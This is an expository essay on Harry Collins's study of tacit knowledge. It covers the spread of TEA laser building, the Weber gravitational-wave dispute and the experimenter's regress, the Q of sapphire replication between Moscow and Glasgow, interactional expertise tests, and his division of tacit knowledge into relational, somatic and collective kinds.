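# Harry Collins on tacit knowledge: from laser replication to the limits of AI

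## Why did no laboratory that Collins studied build a TEA laser from written sources alone?

Harry Collins (born 1943) is a British sociologist of science. Since 1971 he has studied how scientists pass on skills that their papers do not contain, first among laser builders and later among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. He has also used this work to argue about what machines can and cannot learn. His central subject is tacit knowledge, which is knowledge or ability that people have not put or cannot put into words, diagrams or formulas, and that passes from one person to another by personal contact. His first case was the spread of a new kind of laser around 1970, and he was still discussing it fifty years later.

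### Where the idea came from

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, who summed up the idea as "we can know more than we can tell". In his best-known example, people ride bicycles without being able to state the rules that keep them upright, and hearing the rules does not teach a beginner to ride. Polanyi also held that explicit knowledge depends on tacit knowledge, because somebody has to understand and apply what is stated. He was mainly interested in the individual knower, such as the scientist who judges that a measurement is good enough or senses that a discovery is close.

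*Cracking the Crystal in STS* (Fetz and Collins 2018) traces nearly all of Collins's later thinking to *The Idea of a Social Science*, the 1958 book in which Peter Winch applied Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy to the study of society. Wittgenstein had argued that a rule does not contain the rules for its own application. Someone told "do not walk too close to others in the street" must already know how close is too close and how that distance shrinks in a crowd, and any further rule would raise the same difficulty. People can follow such rules because they share a way of living and speaking, which Wittgenstein called a form of life. When Collins came across Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* in about 1968, he took Kuhn's "paradigms", the assumptions and practices that a scientific field shares, to be forms of life too. On this view, a newcomer to a science is learning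 something like a language.

Collins (1974) uses school algebra as an illustration in *The TEA Set*. You can sensibly say that a teacher taught you to solve equations in a particular week, because the teacher gave you rules such as "change side, change sign", but it makes no sense to say that the teacher taught you to use symbols that week. Yet a pupil who did not know that x means the same in chalk as in print could not have followed the rules.

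Collins had not heard of Polanyi when he first wrote up the laser study in 1971, in a master's dissertation at the University of Essex titled "The Sociology of the CO2 Laser". When he later sent a paper to the journal *Science Studies*, a referee remarked that its subject was tacit knowledge, and Collins put the phrase into the title. He later learned that the referee was the sociologist Michael Mulkay. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of a later book, Collins regards the phrase as a mixed blessing, because it helped readers place the paper but also led them to expect a theory of personal insight, when he cared about what groups know and how that knowledge spreads.

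### The laser and the laboratories

TEA stands for "transversely excited atmospheric pressure". In a carbon dioxide laser, an electric discharge pumps the gas, raising its molecules to a higher energy, which they then give up as a beam of infrared radiation. In the late 1960s, many laboratories were trying to get more power out of gas lasers by raising the pressure. But above a few torr (atmospheric pressure is about 760 torr), the current tends to jump across the gas in an arc instead of spreading evenly, which leaves most of the gas unpumped. Until 1970, the highest published operating pressure was about half an atmosphere.

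A Canadian defence laboratory had already solved the problem. Collins gave most of the laboratories false names and calls this one Origin. Its physicists sent the current in pulses too short for an arc to build up, and they ran the discharge across the laser's axis instead of along it, which kept the voltage manageable. They called the first version "pin-bar" after the shape of its electrodes. In the later "double discharge" version, a preliminary discharge ionises the gas to prepare it for the main pulse. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000. Anyone who had built one pin-bar laser could build another in a few days, though a double-discharge laser might take several weeks because of the machining.

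Origin had its first device running early in 1968, but the work stayed classified for two years. Most British scientists heard of it from a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970, and the first article in a physics journal followed in June. Collins began looking for British builders in the summer of 1971, some months before anyone could buy a TEA laser. He used a snowball method, asking at each laboratory for the names of others, and found seven: a government defence laboratory that he calls Grimbledon, a second government laboratory and five university departments. To check for any he had missed, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, went through grant applications to the Science Research Council, and searched for papers that cited the original articles. These checks found three, four and one of the seven respectively, and no new ones. He conducted long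 interviews at each laboratory and looked over the apparatus, and later did the same at the five North American laboratories that were the source of the technique in Britain.

Collins could tell whether scientists had learned to build a laser by whether theirs worked, a clear test that students of scientific communication seldom have. Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) with Collins describes a beam strong enough to make the laboratory wall smoke. Sociologists at the time were mapping scientific communities with questionnaires and citation counts, which Collins thought recorded the exchange of statements but missed the transfer of skills.

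Nobody Collins spoke to had built a TEA laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, although several had tried and papers citing the first article were appearing at about thirteen a quarter. Apart from Origin, the laboratories in the study learned by visiting a laboratory that had a working laser, telephoning it, or exchanging people with it. Of the twelve transfers of know-how that Collins charted, four involved somebody moving for a longer period, on a fellowship, on a student placement or to work. A single visit was often not enough, and builders who failed after returning home would telephone or visit again.

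Every laboratory that passed on the skill had built a working laser. Respondents told Collins of two failed attempts to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built one. He took this to mean that the knowledge could not be separated from the people who practised it. The two reports are suggestive but second-hand, and the go-between may not have had all the particulars.

How the skill spread depended a good deal on who knew whom. Six of the twelve links grew out of earlier exchanges about other equipment, and one American link arose because a member of the laboratory seeking help had been best man at the wedding of someone in another department of the laboratory that gave it. The six British laboratories other than Grimbledon hardly helped one another. Collins found that eight of the fifteen possible pairs did not know of each other's interest in the laser, but when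 he supplied the names, nobody got in touch. They went instead to Grimbledon, which was far enough ahead to have little to fear from sharing.

### Electrodes and leads

A double-discharge laser needs electrodes of a particular curved shape, the Rogowski profile. One source laboratory supplied the shape as a set of equations and gave the impression that it had to be machined very exactly. A laboratory that tried to follow this specification could not overcome the difficulties. Meanwhile, another British laboratory had cut the shapes roughly from templates and finished them with a file, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked perfectly well. The laboratory that followed the equations lacked one fact, that rough electrodes would do, and the source laboratory was apparently in no position to supply it. Collins estimates that knowing this would have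 saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

The second example comes from Bob Harrison, a physicist whom Collins worked alongside as Harrison built his first TEA laser, and with whom he published a joint account in 1975. Collins (2010) reprints his description of the episode in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. The laser draws its pulse from large capacitors, which store charge, and leads connect the top capacitors to the top electrode. Harrison knew that these leads had to be "short", but when he made them short as he understood the word, the laser did not work. Eventually he found that making them short by the standards of people who built TEA lasers meant turning the heavy capacitors upside down and mounting them above the bench in a strong steel frame, so that their terminals sat very close to the electrode.

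A lead has inductance, which opposes rapid changes of current and increases with the lead's length. A long lead therefore slows the pulse, which has to be very fast to happen before an arc forms. Builders later understood the electronics and could set a limit of eight inches (20 cm) on the top lead. Before that, people who copied an existing laser got a short lead without thinking about it, because they copied the awkward frame as well. People who worked from a circuit diagram, which doesn't show how long a lead should be, naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, and this made the top lead too long.

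A scientist at Origin saw that another laboratory's laser worked because of the inductance of a transformer, which builders then thought quite insignificant. He told Collins that he could see this only because of his previous experience.

### Unwritten or unwritable?

Written sources failed partly because scientists withheld information. Collins judged that the early articles were published to establish priority, and some of his respondents thought they would mislead a builder more than help. A member of Origin told him that an article always gives enough to prove that you have done the thing but never enough to let others do it. Laboratories also withheld information from visitors. Hosts might show only part of the apparatus, or answer every question truthfully but volunteer nothing, so visitors who did not know what to ask could leave without details they needed. No laboratory refused a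 visit outright, and Collins found no military or commercial motive in Britain for hiding the design. But the university groups were competing, and some feared that larger laboratories would pick up their ideas and overtake them.

The hosts were often ignorant too, so secrecy cannot explain everything. One builder had four contradictory theories of how the double-discharge laser worked. Nobody could have published the eight-inch rule before somebody had worked it out. This seems to me the most valuable part of the study, and it does not depend on how many laboratories Collins visited.

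His more general claim does depend on that. A dozen laboratories and one device make a small sample, and he chose it to illustrate an argument he already held on philosophical grounds. He acknowledges this and adds that the field was probably unusually suitable. It was new, so the scientists had not absorbed the craft as students, and it was experimental, so the craft showed in visible objects. He reports that several people had failed from print, but not how many, or how long they tried. Failure was common after visits too, and even finished lasers were unreliable. One respondent said the big ones worked perhaps one day in five. A laboratory that gave up on a printed design after a month might therefore have succeeded after six months.

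Collins did not claim that building from print was impossible. He noted that a laboratory might reinvent the device without reading anything. Grimbledon and a French laboratory had come close, as they were no more than six months behind Origin with a double-discharge laser, though they seem not to have thought of the simpler pin-bar design. In practice, the skill spread through contact with a successful builder, which was very likely the easiest way but not the only conceivable one.

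Collins's best examples of tacit knowledge can both be put into words: "Keep the top lead under eight inches" and "the electrodes need not be exact". Yet in 1974 he wrote that all knowledge rests partly on tacit rules "which may be impossible to formulate in principle". In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) more carefully defined tacit knowledge as things that pass by personal contact but "cannot be, or have not been" set out in words, formulas or diagrams. He also allowed that scientists often come to recognise and explain what they had been doing unawares. By 2010 he had a name, relational tacit knowledge, for things that people could say but do not, whether from secrecy, oversight or not knowing what the other person needs to hear. In his reply to reviewers, Collins conceded that a lot of the laser builders' tacit knowledge was of this sort.

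The concession is large, but it does not refute Wittgenstein's point about rules. Harrison had a rule but misread it, because "short" meant something different to him than to experienced builders. The figure of eight inches corrected the misunderstanding only because every physicist already knows how to measure a length. Printed instructions still depend on a practice that writer and reader share, and the more they share, the less the instructions have to spell out. Collins draws much the same conclusion in 2010. He grants that long enough descriptions might have worked in the 1970s, and he expects shorter ones to suffice as laser building becomes part of a physicist's ordinary training. But he still denies that anyone could write down all such knowledge at once. Collins and Thorne (2026) repeat in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that as a science develops, some of what is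 tacit becomes explicit, but never all of it. The laser study fits this view but could hardly prove it, since it followed one device for a few years.

A better test of written instructions was under way when Collins's 1974 paper went to press. The *Review of Scientific Instruments* had published unusually full instructions for a double-discharge laser, with scale drawings, photographs, directions for making a special machining tool, and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university laboratory set out to build the laser from them. It first telephoned the authors to ask whether the stated tolerances were correct, and after the call it decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium and to contract the work out. The call meant that the laboratory was no longer working from written sources alone. Collins left the result open, saying only that it should be interesting.

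Collins's later accounts draw a sharper contrast between good instructions and failed lasers than the original evidence supports. The replication of the laser is one of three case studies in *Changing Order* (Collins, 1985), and in 2010 he cited that book for a case in which an article in the *Review of Scientific Instruments* had not been enough. He also wrote in 2010 that the 1974 paper had already made this clear, but it had not. In the interview with Physics Today, he said that the journals had contained "very good information" about how to build the laser, but did not mention the early articles that his respondents had found so unhelpful.

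By the mid-1970s, the difficulties in building a TEA laser had changed. In *A high stability TEA CO2 laser system*, Maggs recalls setting out at Essex in 1974 to combine everything then known about TEA laser design. The drawbacks to overcome were pulses that varied in power and shape, radio noise from the discharge, and a rate of only one or two pulses a second. Maggs does not list getting the gas to lase at all among them. However, Maggs worked in a university department with experience of lasers and does not separate what came from papers from what came from colleagues, so we cannot tell from the memoir whether anyone ever built a TEA laser from written sources alone.

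## What did gravitational-wave physics show about skill, trust and replication?

When Collins toured laboratories in Britain and North America in 1972, he meant to follow the spread of skill among gravitational-wave physicists, as with TEA lasers. Anyone could see whether a TEA laser worked, but he could not tell which physicists had a working detector, and they were arguing about that themselves. Collins told Physics Today that he realised the problem while driving across Nevada at the end of the trip, and that for about twenty minutes he thought the project had failed. Then it occurred to him to study how scientists in a disputed field decide whether their apparatus is working.

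### Weber's signals

Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts that accelerating masses give off gravitational waves, which should make large solid objects vibrate very slightly as they pass. Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, set up large aluminium bars and checked whether two widely separated bars vibrated together more often than chance would explain. From 1969 he reported detecting the waves. Franklin (2010), in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, puts Weber's detection rate at about a thousand times what Einstein's theory led physicists to expect. But Weber also reported that the events followed a 24-hour cycle, as if they came from the centre of the galaxy, and James Levine, one of his critics, later recalled that this cycle persuaded several groups to try to repeat the work. The cycle later disappeared. Six other experiments found nothing, and by 1975 nearly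 all physicists had rejected the claim.

Collins asked what those six failures proved. Suppose a second laboratory builds a detector and sees nothing. Perhaps no detectable waves are reaching the Earth, or perhaps the detector is bad. Building a detector takes skill, and part of that skill is tacit, so nobody can vouch for the apparatus just by checking it against a written specification. The surest sign of a competent experiment is that it gives the right result, but physicists built the detectors to find out whether the right result was a signal or nothing. They can therefore argue indefinitely about whose experiment was good. Collins (2018), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, traces this reasoning to his first paper on the subject, in 1975. Ten years later he named the circle the experimenter's regress. The laser builders did not face this problem because they agreed on what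 a working laser did.

Collins (1981) argues in *Son of Seven Sexes* that the end of the Weber dispute depended on how physicists chose to interpret their results. A physicist who detected no waves could conclude either that there were none or that the experiment was not good enough. Richard Garwin was the first to publish an unequivocal rejection of Weber's findings, which seems to have prompted others to do the same. Garwin disliked this account. In *Actor’s and Analysts’ Categories in the Social Analysis of Science*, Collins quotes a 2001 letter in which Garwin told him that science advances through better instruments and published results, not through "gossip". Collins answers that Garwin does not understand his own world, but admits he has no fully worked-out justification for overruling the people he studies.

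### Could calibration settle it?

Allan Franklin, a physicist turned historian and philosopher of science, thinks the published record is enough to explain why Weber lost. His main argument is about calibration, which means checking that an apparatus can reproduce something already known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) gives the example of a new spectrometer, which scientists can trust more if it shows the known spectrum of hydrogen. Weber's critics fed pulses of known energy into their bars and detected them. Weber's method of analysis failed to detect such pulses, both when he used it and when his critics did.

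Weber's critics also exchanged data and computer programs to check one another's work. When they tried Weber's preferred analysis on their own data, they still found nothing. Weber admitted to a programming error that had produced spurious coincidences. He had also reported coincidences between two detectors from data that turned out to have been recorded four hours apart.

Collins replies that calibration did not have to end the argument, because nobody had a known gravitational wave to feed into a detector. The critics used an electrical pulse instead, and one could dispute whether the pulse acted on the bar as a wave would. Collins thinks Weber could have supported his case for longer if he had refused to accept the test. He also denies believing that Weber's critics were irrational or that replication is impossible, two views he thinks Franklin attributes to him.

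Weber conceded that his critics' method was better at detecting short pulses, and concluded that real gravitational waves must arrive in longer ones. But Ronald Drever's group had already looked for longer pulses without success. Weber had also suggested that a bar might store energy that a weak wave could release, which would make it more sensitive than anyone supposed. Drever's group tested this by feeding pulses too weak to detect into their own bar for two months, and none became detectable. Collins is right that nothing forced Weber to give in, and Weber defended his results until his death in 2000. Yet each defence needed a new assumption, and physicists could test some of these assumptions without first agreeing on whether the waves were there. The regress therefore seems to me to explain well why one failed replication settles little, but less well why a series of checks persuaded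 almost everybody.

Franklin and Collins eventually moved closer to agreement. In a joint chapter published in 2016, *Two Kinds of Case Study and a New Agreement*, both say that the acceptance of scientific results has a social component. They still disagree about how much weight to give interviews compared with published papers, and about what some of the physicists intended.

Trevor Pinch, a sociologist who had written several books with Collins, made a different criticism. In *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, Pinch (2013) finds a tension between two of Collins's best-known ideas. Collins writes about tacit knowledge as a realist, for whom a laser builder either has the skill or lacks it, and whether the laser works shows which. But he writes about the regress as a constructivist, for whom scientists settle by agreement what counts as a good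 experiment. Collins and Evans, in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, even hold that a scientific community decides at the same time which theory is correct, which experiments are reliable and which scientists are skilled. If so, it is hard to see how anyone could explain a failed experiment by a lack of skill while the dispute is still going on.

Collins comes closest to an answer with what he calls methodological relativism. Since 1981 he has held that nobody can know whether nature determines scientists' long-term conclusions, but that a sociologist who explains a belief by its truth will stop looking for social causes too soon. He applied this rule even to the detection of September 2015, which physicists accepted. Within four days of the signal he was convinced, as a member of the community, that it was "the real thing", but as a sociologist he still had to explain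 why others believed in it without assuming it was real. The rule is coherent as a way of working, but it does not settle whether to take a realist attitude to skill itself. In his most detailed study of skill among these physicists, Collins simply took one.

### The Q of sapphire

Later detectors, called interferometers, use laser light to measure tiny changes in the distance between mirrors. The mirrors themselves vibrate, and physicists want each one to ring with a very pure tone so that its vibrations do not spread into the frequencies where they are looking for gravitational waves. The quality factor, or Q, measures this purity. An object with a high Q rings for a long time after something strikes it.

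For about twenty years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported Qs of up to 4×10⁸ (400 million) for sapphire at room temperature. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow had tried to match this, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had got above about 5×10⁷. Q can be converted into a decay time using the formula Q = πfτ, where f is the frequency of the vibration and τ is the time its amplitude takes to fall to 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of its starting value. The small test crystals vibrated around 40,000 times a second, so a Q of 4×10⁸ corresponds to a τ of about 53 minutes, while a Q of 2×10⁷, the best Glasgow could manage at first, corresponds to under three minutes.

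Western physicists had some reason to believe the Russians. Collins explains that a vibrating crystal can lose energy in many ways an experimenter may not notice but can hardly gain it by accident, so mistakes nearly always make the Q look too low. In this respect, the sapphire work was more like the laser than Weber's bars. But the measurement also took craft skill. One scientist told Collins that it involved a great deal of "black magic", and the Moscow group let people think it might have special crystals developed for military use. Some Western universities had told the Russians that they did not trust the findings.

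In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying 20 ways of suspending it, but never got a Q above about 2×10⁷. When they emailed Checkhov, he checked the Moscow notebooks and told them that the piece was not as good as he had said. Collins remarks that in research on the paranormal, people would treat such a sequence of events almost as disproof.

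The Glasgow group continued to trust Checkhov. Its leader, "Donald", told Collins that after working with someone for a week "you either trust them or you don't", and that he had seen the apparatus improve or get worse just as Checkhov predicted. Checkhov returned in the summer of 1999 with another piece of sapphire. In mid-June, after some 90 hours in the laboratory in one week, he and the group measured a Q of more than 10⁸. They got a similar result with a crystal grown in America, which made it unlikely that the high Q depended on using Russian sapphire. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

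Donald gave this interview after the success, so he may have remembered being more confident than he was. Still, the group had spent three weeks on a crystal that did not perform well and then worked with Checkhov again, so their trust was probably real. It is harder to judge whether that trust was a reliable guide, because this is a case in which it turned out to be right.

The experimenters hung the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, set it vibrating with an electric field, and watched the vibration die away with a small laser interferometer. Any energy that leaked into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air would lower the measured Q. Glasgow had been using steel piano wire. Checkhov brought very fine Chinese silk thread, which the Russians had found by trial and error to be better than other silks. Tungsten wire could improve the Q by a further factor of two, but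 it had to be polished to just the right degree and was harder to clamp. The clamp had to grip the thread sharply where it entered, but not so sharply as to cut it, and Checkhov would keep adjusting the clamp by tiny amounts. He also kept the thread as short as he could, which made it less likely to vibrate in sympathy with the crystal and drain its energy.

Braginsky and his colleagues had mentioned in a book that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal, but no one could put the right amount into words. With too little, the thread stuck and slipped, and with too much, the crystal wobbled. Checkhov had two methods of greasing the thread. One used lard and a second, thicker thread. In the other, he ran the fine thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists adopted the ear method and found that only some of them had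 suitable skin. They wrote in their notebooks about switching from "George-grease" to "Fred-grease".

The group thought they had learned patience most of all. Before Checkhov came, they would get the same Q several times in a morning and be tempted to take that as the answer. Checkhov would go on for days before he believed such a result. He also halved the time spent pumping air out of the chamber, from about two and a half hours, because a poorer vacuum was good enough for everything but the final runs.

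Collins used the case to distinguish five kinds of knowledge that pass by personal contact. Concealed knowledge consists of tricks that scientists keep to themselves or that journals have no room for. Mismatched salience arises when so many things might matter that the expert does not realise what the learner needs to hear, and the learner does not know what to ask. For example, a diagram in the Russian book showed the short thread, but a reader could easily take the drawing as schematic. Ostensive knowledge is what people can convey by pointing, demonstrating or feeling but not in words, such as the right amount of grease. Unrecognised knowledge consists of habits that nobody knows are important, which a visitor picks up by copying. The fifth kind, uncognised or uncognisable knowledge, covers abilities like speaking one's native language, which people exercise without knowing how. Collins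 found none of this kind passing between Moscow and Glasgow, because the two groups already shared the language of physics.

Collins also suggested that papers report how hard a measurement is, so that other scientists know how long to keep trying. His imaginary example is a group that needed 17 months and about 165 runs for its first success, and now needs about seven runs of two hours each for a new sample. Collins calls this a "second order measure of skill". It would take only a few lines of print, though he concedes that under present conventions it would look like an admission of weakness.

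The sapphire study gives a fuller picture of learning by contact than the laser study, because Collins watched some of the measurements and could ask about each step. It does not prove that contact was necessary. In July 1999, an Australian group briefly reported that it had replicated the Russian results independently, using tungsten wire.

### What Collins learned to do himself

Collins became much more involved with these physicists in the mid-1990s, and for about ten years he went to nearly all their conferences and workshops. He could not do their calculations, help build their instruments or contribute to their papers. But by the end of the 1990s he was discussing technical physics with them over meals, and in 2000 he had a heated argument with Barry Barish, the director of the American interferometer project LIGO. Collins used arguments taken from a disaffected member of the project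 to insist that Barish did not yet know enough about noise to build detectors four kilometres long.

He called this ability interactional expertise, meaning fluency in a specialism's spoken language without the ability to do its practical work. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, trace the idea, which predates the name, to a 1990s debate over whether a computer would need a body to be intelligent. One side cited Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been severely disabled from birth but spoke fluently about a world she had hardly handled. Collins concluded that a community needs bodies and practices to develop its language, but that an individual can learn to understand the practices from the language alone. The strongest form of the hypothesis is that no test using only language could distinguish such a person from a practitioner. Collins and Evans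 call this a bold conjecture that may be wrong, and acknowledge that Sacks's account is not a reliable foundation for it.

Collins tested his own understanding of gravitational-wave physics in an experiment that *Nature* reported in 2006. A physicist in the field set seven technical questions, which Collins and a second physicist answered by email. Nine other physicists in the field then tried to identify Collins's answers from the two sets. Seven could not tell, and two thought Collins was the physicist. UPI's *Faking it for physicists* (2006) reported that he had "fooled" the judges. But Collins (2016), in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, insists that the exercise was not a hoax and that his answers showed real understanding.

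The earlier test was small, with seven questions and one opponent, and nobody checked whether another outsider could have passed it. Collins ran a fuller test in 2015, when he thought his expertise was fading. Four gravitational-wave physicists marked answers to eight questions out of a total of 32 points, without knowing who had written them. Three specialists averaged 27 and Collins scored 25. Three astronomers and astrophysicists from the specialists' department averaged only 19, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work averaged 17. General training in physics was evidently not enough, and Collins had something the other outsiders lacked. However, a physicist from another specialism who marked the answers later gave the specialists 25 and Collins only 19. Collins found this puzzling and wondered whether style had played a part.

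When Collins marked the answers himself, he thought that all the physicists had got one question wrong, about why a detector would be built underground. He believed that the main purpose was to escape changes in gravity caused by wind and moving air, as specialists had thought ten years earlier. They had since decided that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more, and Collins discovered that he had missed the change.

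The physicist Alan Sokal, a prominent critic of the sociology of science, was impressed by Collins's performance in the 2006 test. But he told *Nature* that anyone who wants to separate the cultural causes of a scientific belief from the scientific ones needs to know the field almost as well as the researchers do. This matters for the Weber dispute, because whether the evidence against Weber was compelling is partly a question of physics. Collins answers that managers and peer reviewers also make reasonable technical judgements without being able to do the work. That is a fair defence of his competence, but the tests covered standard questions, and agreeing with specialists on those is easier than judging between specialists who disagree.

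Physicists also need to know whom to take seriously. Weber claimed in a 1996 paper that his old signals correlated with bursts of gamma rays, and when Collins asked around, he found that he was the only person who had read it. By 2015 Collins was losing this kind of knowledge. Of the 45 people whose emails he saved in the first two days after the detection, he roughly knew only 20, and he often could not tell how much weight to give the rest. He could catch up on a technical point in a few minutes' conversation, but getting to know the people would take years.

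Collins looked into such judgements by sending a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor who denied that the standard kind of interferometer could detect the waves. One respondent found it "professionally done", with clear figures and well-explained equations. None of them chose to study it further. Collins and Thorne, who use the survey in an argument about large language models, list eight grounds. The first comes from Collins's own knowledge of the field: training directs scientists' attention to some journals and assumptions and away from others. The respondents supplied the remaining seven:

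- The style was wrong in ways that are hard to specify.
- They had never heard of the journal.
- They had never heard of the author.
- They had not come across this article or anything like it by him.
- He had little record of scientific achievement.
- The journal and the paper drew on the same small circle of authors and citations.
- It was a typical cranky attack on relativity, and such attacks were long out of date.

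An outsider could look up some of this, such as the author's record. Collins and Thorne accept that one might even turn the pattern of citations into an index, but they doubt anyone could say where to set the cutoff. In 2015, Collins and his colleagues ran Weber's 1996 paper through the preprint server arXiv's automated screening, and it passed easily. Physicists did not dismiss everything Weber wrote, however. Franklin found that when Weber proposed a startling idea about detecting neutrinos in 1984, nine years after the field had rejected his claim to have detected gravitational waves, other physicists took it seriously enough to criticise it in print and do new experiments.

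## What are the three kinds of tacit knowledge, and does the division hold?

By the time he wrote *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins had spent more than thirty-five years applying the word "tacit" to secrets, knacks and the ability to speak a language. He came to think that he had treated three kinds of knowledge as one, though each is tacit for a different reason, and that he could not separate them without first working out what "explicit" means. The first half of the book therefore explains the explicit, and the second half sorts the tacit by what stops people from making it explicit.

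### Strings and their readers

Collins begins with physical things instead of words. He uses "string" to mean anything with a pattern that somebody could interpret, such as ink on a page, sound waves in the air or the marks that waves leave on a beach. Almost every object qualifies, unless it is completely featureless or completely random. He wanted a term that meant almost nothing, because "symbol" and "icon" already imply that somebody understands them, and he was trying to explain understanding. He later thought that "thing", or the invented word "grom", might have been better.

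A machine can transform a string, as when a computer turns a text file into sound. The same input always gives the same output, and nothing has to understand it. A person can also interpret a string, which requires a language and can go wrong. On this view, a book alone contains no knowledge. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, quotes Collins as saying that "the knowledge is the book and the person reading it". Explicit knowledge is then knowledge that strings can pass on, at least in part and in the right circumstances, which include having a reader who can already interpret them.

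Collins finds four things that people may mean when they call knowledge explicable:

- Elaboration: a longer string succeeds where a shorter one failed, as when someone adds a figure in inches to the instruction to keep a laser's lead short.
- Transformation: a string becomes readable in another form, as when someone decodes a cipher.
- Mechanisation: a machine reproduces the activity.
- Explanation: scientists describe the causes at work.

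Collins counts a skill as explicit, in a sense, if a machine can perform it or science can explain it, even if the machine or explanation is of no use to someone trying to learn the skill. He admits that he has no theory of why "explicit" should have four meanings and not three or five.

### Relational, somatic and collective

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but do not, only because of how they relate to one another. It can be made explicit fairly easily, at least a bit at a time. *Troubling the Tacit* (Amidon, 2022) lists four sub-types, the first four categories Collins drew from the sapphire measurements. Concealed knowledge becomes explicit when its owner decides to share it, and mismatched salience ends when the expert finds out what the visitor does not know. Unrecognised knowledge takes longer because somebody must first notice it. Ostensive knowledge,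 such as the right amount of grease on a thread, fits less obviously, since words cannot convey it even when both sides try. But a sample or a demonstration can, and both count as strings on Collins's broad definition. Speaking one's native language, his example of the fifth category, now belongs mainly to the collective kind.

Somatic tacit knowledge is tacit because of how human bodies and brains work. Skilled typists slow down when they pay attention to the keys. Collins thinks this comes from the typists rather than the task, since a machine could type from a clear printed page at least as fast. In his view, somatic knowledge can therefore be made explicit in principle, through mechanisation or scientific explanation. Amidon writes that it cannot be made explicit, which is roughly true for a learner but is not Collins's view.

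Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and people acquire it only by taking part in the group's life. It includes knowing how to speak acceptably and what counts as rude or funny in a particular setting. Collins can foresee no way of making this kind explicit. He calls the three kinds weak, medium and strong, according to how hard they are to make explicit.

The three kinds are hard to tell apart from the inside because they usually occur together, feel alike to the person who has them, and are learned through contact with someone who already has them. Henry, in *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, applied the scheme to a study in which he and his colleagues had filmed visits to the doctor and then interviewed doctors and patients about the recordings. Most of their comments concerned things they had failed to notice at the time, which Henry classes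 as relational. But one patient said she was satisfied because her doctor was much kinder than her previous one, and that judgement depends on a shared sense of what kindness in a doctor looks like. Henry had nearly finished the study before he read the book, so the study shows that the categories can be used but does not test them.

### A bicycle and a loaf of bread

Polanyi used cycling to show that people can do what they cannot explain, yet in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* he also gave a rule for keeping a bicycle upright. A rider who starts to tip must steer in the direction the bicycle is falling, along a curve whose radius r is proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed and α the angle of tilt. For small angles, r = v²/(gα), with α in radians and g the acceleration due to gravity. A cyclist moving at 5 metres a second who tips 5 degrees to the left therefore has to steer left along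 a curve with a radius of about 29 metres.

No human rider can work this out in time. If the rider's weight is about a metre above the ground, an uncorrected tilt nearly triples every third of a second. Collins asks us to imagine riding on the Moon, where things fall more slowly and a rider might be able to use the rule as an instruction. The actual Moon would help only a little, because its gravity is about a sixth of the Earth's and the fall would take about two and a half times as long. On a small asteroid, the rider would have plenty of time for the calculation. Collins's point still holds, because the same rule applies in each place and only the rider's chance of using it changes. He concludes that balancing is tacit for us because our brains are slow compared with a falling bicycle. A robot with faster reactions might use the formula, and Philosophia Scientiæ's *Call for Papers* for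 a special issue on the book pointed out that bicycle-riding robots already existed.

The rule is incomplete, since a rider at speed begins a turn by briefly steering the other way, usually without knowing it. Taber also doubts that people learn to balance mainly from other people. He thinks advice and encouragement spare learners some bruises, but that they acquire the skill by trying, falling and feeling what works. Collins grants that somebody could rediscover cycling alone, as the first cyclist must have done. If Taber is right, balancing is a weak example of knowledge passed on through personal contact, though it remains a good example of an ability that people have but cannot explain.

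Riding in traffic poses a different problem, which extra time would not solve. A cyclist has to know the unspoken conventions of the road, which vary greatly between places, periods and cultures, as Knowledge Problem (2010) stresses in its discussion of the book. Collins criticises the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart for overlooking this difference. Their account of how people learn to drive treats traffic as one more thing to master after engine sounds and gears. But the behaviour that other drivers expect varies from country to country, whereas changing gear is much the same everywhere.

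Collins had drawn a related distinction with the philosopher Martin Kusch in *The Shape of Actions* (1998). People are content to perform a mimeomorphic action with the same movements every time, so a person or machine can reproduce it by copying the movements, without understanding the action. A military salute is an example, and DevelopSense, a website on software testing, cites Collins and Kusch's example of a golf swing, in which players try to eliminate variation. A polimorphic action draws on collective tacit knowledge and requires people to vary their movements to suit the social situation. For example, people need to greet a friend, a judge and a crying child differently, and random variation would not help because the differences have to be ones that other people recognise as appropriate.

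Both types of action can occur in a single craft. The management scholars Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi had claimed that engineers made a master baker's tacit knowledge explicit and built it into a home bread machine and its manual. Rodrigo Ribeiro and Collins tested this in *The bread-making machine* (2007) by making bread with and without such a machine and comparing what people did. Collins concluded that a machine can take over much of a baker's work but cannot judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. A manufacturer could set a numerical tolerance, but somebody who knows what customers expect of bread would have to choose the number. The baker might also have a trick that nobody has asked about, which would be relational tacit knowledge, and a feel for the dough, which would be at least partly somatic.

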